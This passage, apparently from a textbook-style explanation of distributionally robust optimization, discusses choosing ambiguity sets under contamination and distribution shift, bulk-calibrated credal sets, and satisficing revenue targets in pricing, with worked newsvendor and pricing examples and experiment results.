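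Raising the order to 130 lowers the sensitivity by 8 per cent and adds about 1 per cent to the expected cost. Going from 130 to 150 lowers the sensitivity by a further 29 per cent but adds 25 per cent to the expected cost. Many shops would stop near 130. The table shows how exposed the shop is to any small error in the prior, whether from sampling or from change, but not how large an error to expect.

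### When the world differs from the sample

A decision maker who knows what kind of change or damage to expect can use that knowledge to choose both the type of set and its size. In *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026) suggest an order-infinity ball for measurement noise with a known bound, which becomes the radius. For data with outliers they suggest a total variation ball whose radius reflects the share of outliers, and for data from a different population an order-2 ball whose radius reflects the difference. Neither an order-infinity ball nor a total variation ball protects every guarantee, so a decision maker who uses one should still check the chosen decision.

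When there are several imperfect sources, Şen and colleagues build an ambiguity set from each and keep only the priors that belong to every set, which gives a smaller set than pooling the sources. This can take a lot of computation. For three Wasserstein balls around records of 100 observations each, exact methods must consider a million combinations, whereas the size of their approximation grows with the total number of observations, here 300. In a test with a classifier trained on noisy moments and histograms, the approximation fell short of the best attainable performance by roughly half as much as a single set did.

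Outliers cause a particular difficulty when costs have no upper limit. In *Huber contamination*, a share ε of the probability comes from an arbitrary prior R, and the rest from the reference prior. The worst-case expected cost is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[h] + \varepsilon \sup_{\theta\in\Theta} h(\theta).$$

The newsvendor loses 4 for each unit short, so if demand has no upper limit, the supremum is infinite, and so is the worst case for every order and every positive ε. The worst case then cannot help the shop choose an order. A Wasserstein ball avoids this by limiting the average distance the opponent can move probability.

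In *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) instead confine the contamination to a bounded *bulk set* that holds most of the probability. They use one part of the data to choose its centre and shape, and m other observations to choose its size. With 95 per cent confidence, the true probability of a set with this centre and shape, whatever its size, is at most √(ln 40/(2m)) below the share of the m observations inside it. For m = 1,000 this margin is 4.3 percentage points, so a bulk set that includes 990 of the 1,000 observations holds at least 94.7 per cent of the true probability.

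The robust cost is (1 − ε) times the average cost inside the bulk set, plus ε times the highest cost in it. Suppose the shop's reference prior is normal, its bulk set runs from 20 to 180 units, and ε is 0.1. The shop should then order about 136 units instead of 125, and its worst-case expected cost is about 57.

Chen and colleagues separately bound the cost of states outside the bulk set. This bound needs a limit on how heavy the tail of the cost will be after the change, and the analyst cannot determine that limit from old data. The true share of contamination cannot be determined from old data either, so in practice the analyst chooses ε by testing.

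Their first experiment has five products with heavy-tailed demand, and sudden surges affect 0, 10 or 20 per cent of the test cases. Over 100 repetitions, their method gave the best trade-off between the average cost and its variance whenever there were surges. Without surges, a large ε made the method too cautious, but with the best choice of ε it did about as well as the best alternatives. Their method took 1.3 seconds per run, compared with 23.5 seconds for a Wasserstein method designed to withstand outliers.

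In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted California house prices. They trained their model on the eastern half of the data and tested it on the western 20 per cent, leaving out the 30 per cent in between. To choose ε, they set aside whole geographical blocks of the eastern data, which imitates a move to a new area better than setting aside random houses.

| Method | Average error | Average of the worst 2% of errors |
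|---|---|---|
| Bulk-calibrated set | $107,000 | $239,000 |
| Wasserstein ball | $123,000 | $265,000 |
| Ordinary training | $127,000 | $277,000 |

The third experiment classifies online comments and measures accuracy for each of 16 groups, defined by the identity mentioned and the correct label. Ordinary training achieved 89.1 per cent accuracy on average but only 2.2 per cent in the worst group. GroupDRO, which minimises the loss in the worst group, achieved 77.0 per cent on average and 45.6 per cent in the worst group. Adding a contamination layer to GroupDRO raised these to 82.8 and 51.6 per cent. All methods used a simple linear classifier on fixed features, so the results compare training objectives but are a poor guide to the best attainable accuracy.

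### A revenue target instead of a radius

A seller may have no idea how far valuations will move but know how much revenue she needs. Ma, Lu and Long (2026), in *From Optimization to Satisficing*, start from such a target τ. Their seller looks for the pricing rule with the smallest k such that

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[v] \;\ge\; \tau - k\,W(\pi,\hat\pi) \quad \text{for every prior } \pi.$$

The rule's *fragility*, k, is the largest shortfall in revenue below the target per unit of distance between the true prior and the reference prior. The target cannot exceed the highest revenue achievable under the reference prior.

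Suppose the reference prior is uniform between 0 and 1, so the seller can earn at most 0.25, and suppose her target is 0.20. The best rule is to draw a price p at random between about 0.14 and 0.86, with density proportional to 1/p, which has a fragility of 0.56. The best fixed price is 0.40, with a fragility of 2. If the true prior is at distance 0.05 from the reference prior, the random price earns at least 0.17 on average, while the fixed price guarantees only 0.10.

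This is the penalised problem used to repair fragile guarantees, with k in place of λ. Ma and colleagues prove that a target and a radius give the same pricing rule if the target equals the guarantee over the ball plus k times the radius. A target of 0.20 corresponds to a radius of about 0.135. A manager can therefore choose a target instead of a radius, which may be easier.

The equivalence matters for the comparison of the two approaches, which sets the target equal to the guarantee over the ball. A guarantee of 0.20 requires a radius of only about 0.031. The experiments therefore compare a rule optimal for a radius of 0.135 with one optimal for a radius of about 0.031, and the differences reflect the size of the ball.

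In one example, half the buyers value the good at 0.25, 30 per cent at 0.50 and 20 per cent at 0.75:

| Valuation | Chance of buying, satisficing rule | Average payment | Chance of buying, ball rule | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 31% | 0.06 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.50 | 70% | 0.20 | 62% | 0.23 |
| 0.75 | 93% | 0.34 | 100% | 0.46 |

Ma and colleagues prove that the satisficing rule leaves every buyer better off when the reference prior has an increasing hazard rate, as the uniform and the normal do. The seller earns slightly less, 0.158 on average instead of 0.163.

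The reference prior stayed uniform, while the true valuations were drawn from a range of beta distributions. The satisficing rule earned more than the ball rule when the target was high and most valuations were low. In this comparison, a high target means a small ball, which gives the ball rule little protection against low valuations. With lower targets or less skewed valuations, the ball rule earned more.

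In the three-buyer example, a fixed price of 0.40 earns 0.20, more than either random rule, because half the buyers accept it. But if the middle group values the good at 0.39 instead of 0.50, the fixed price earns only 0.08, while the satisficing rule still earns about 0.14.
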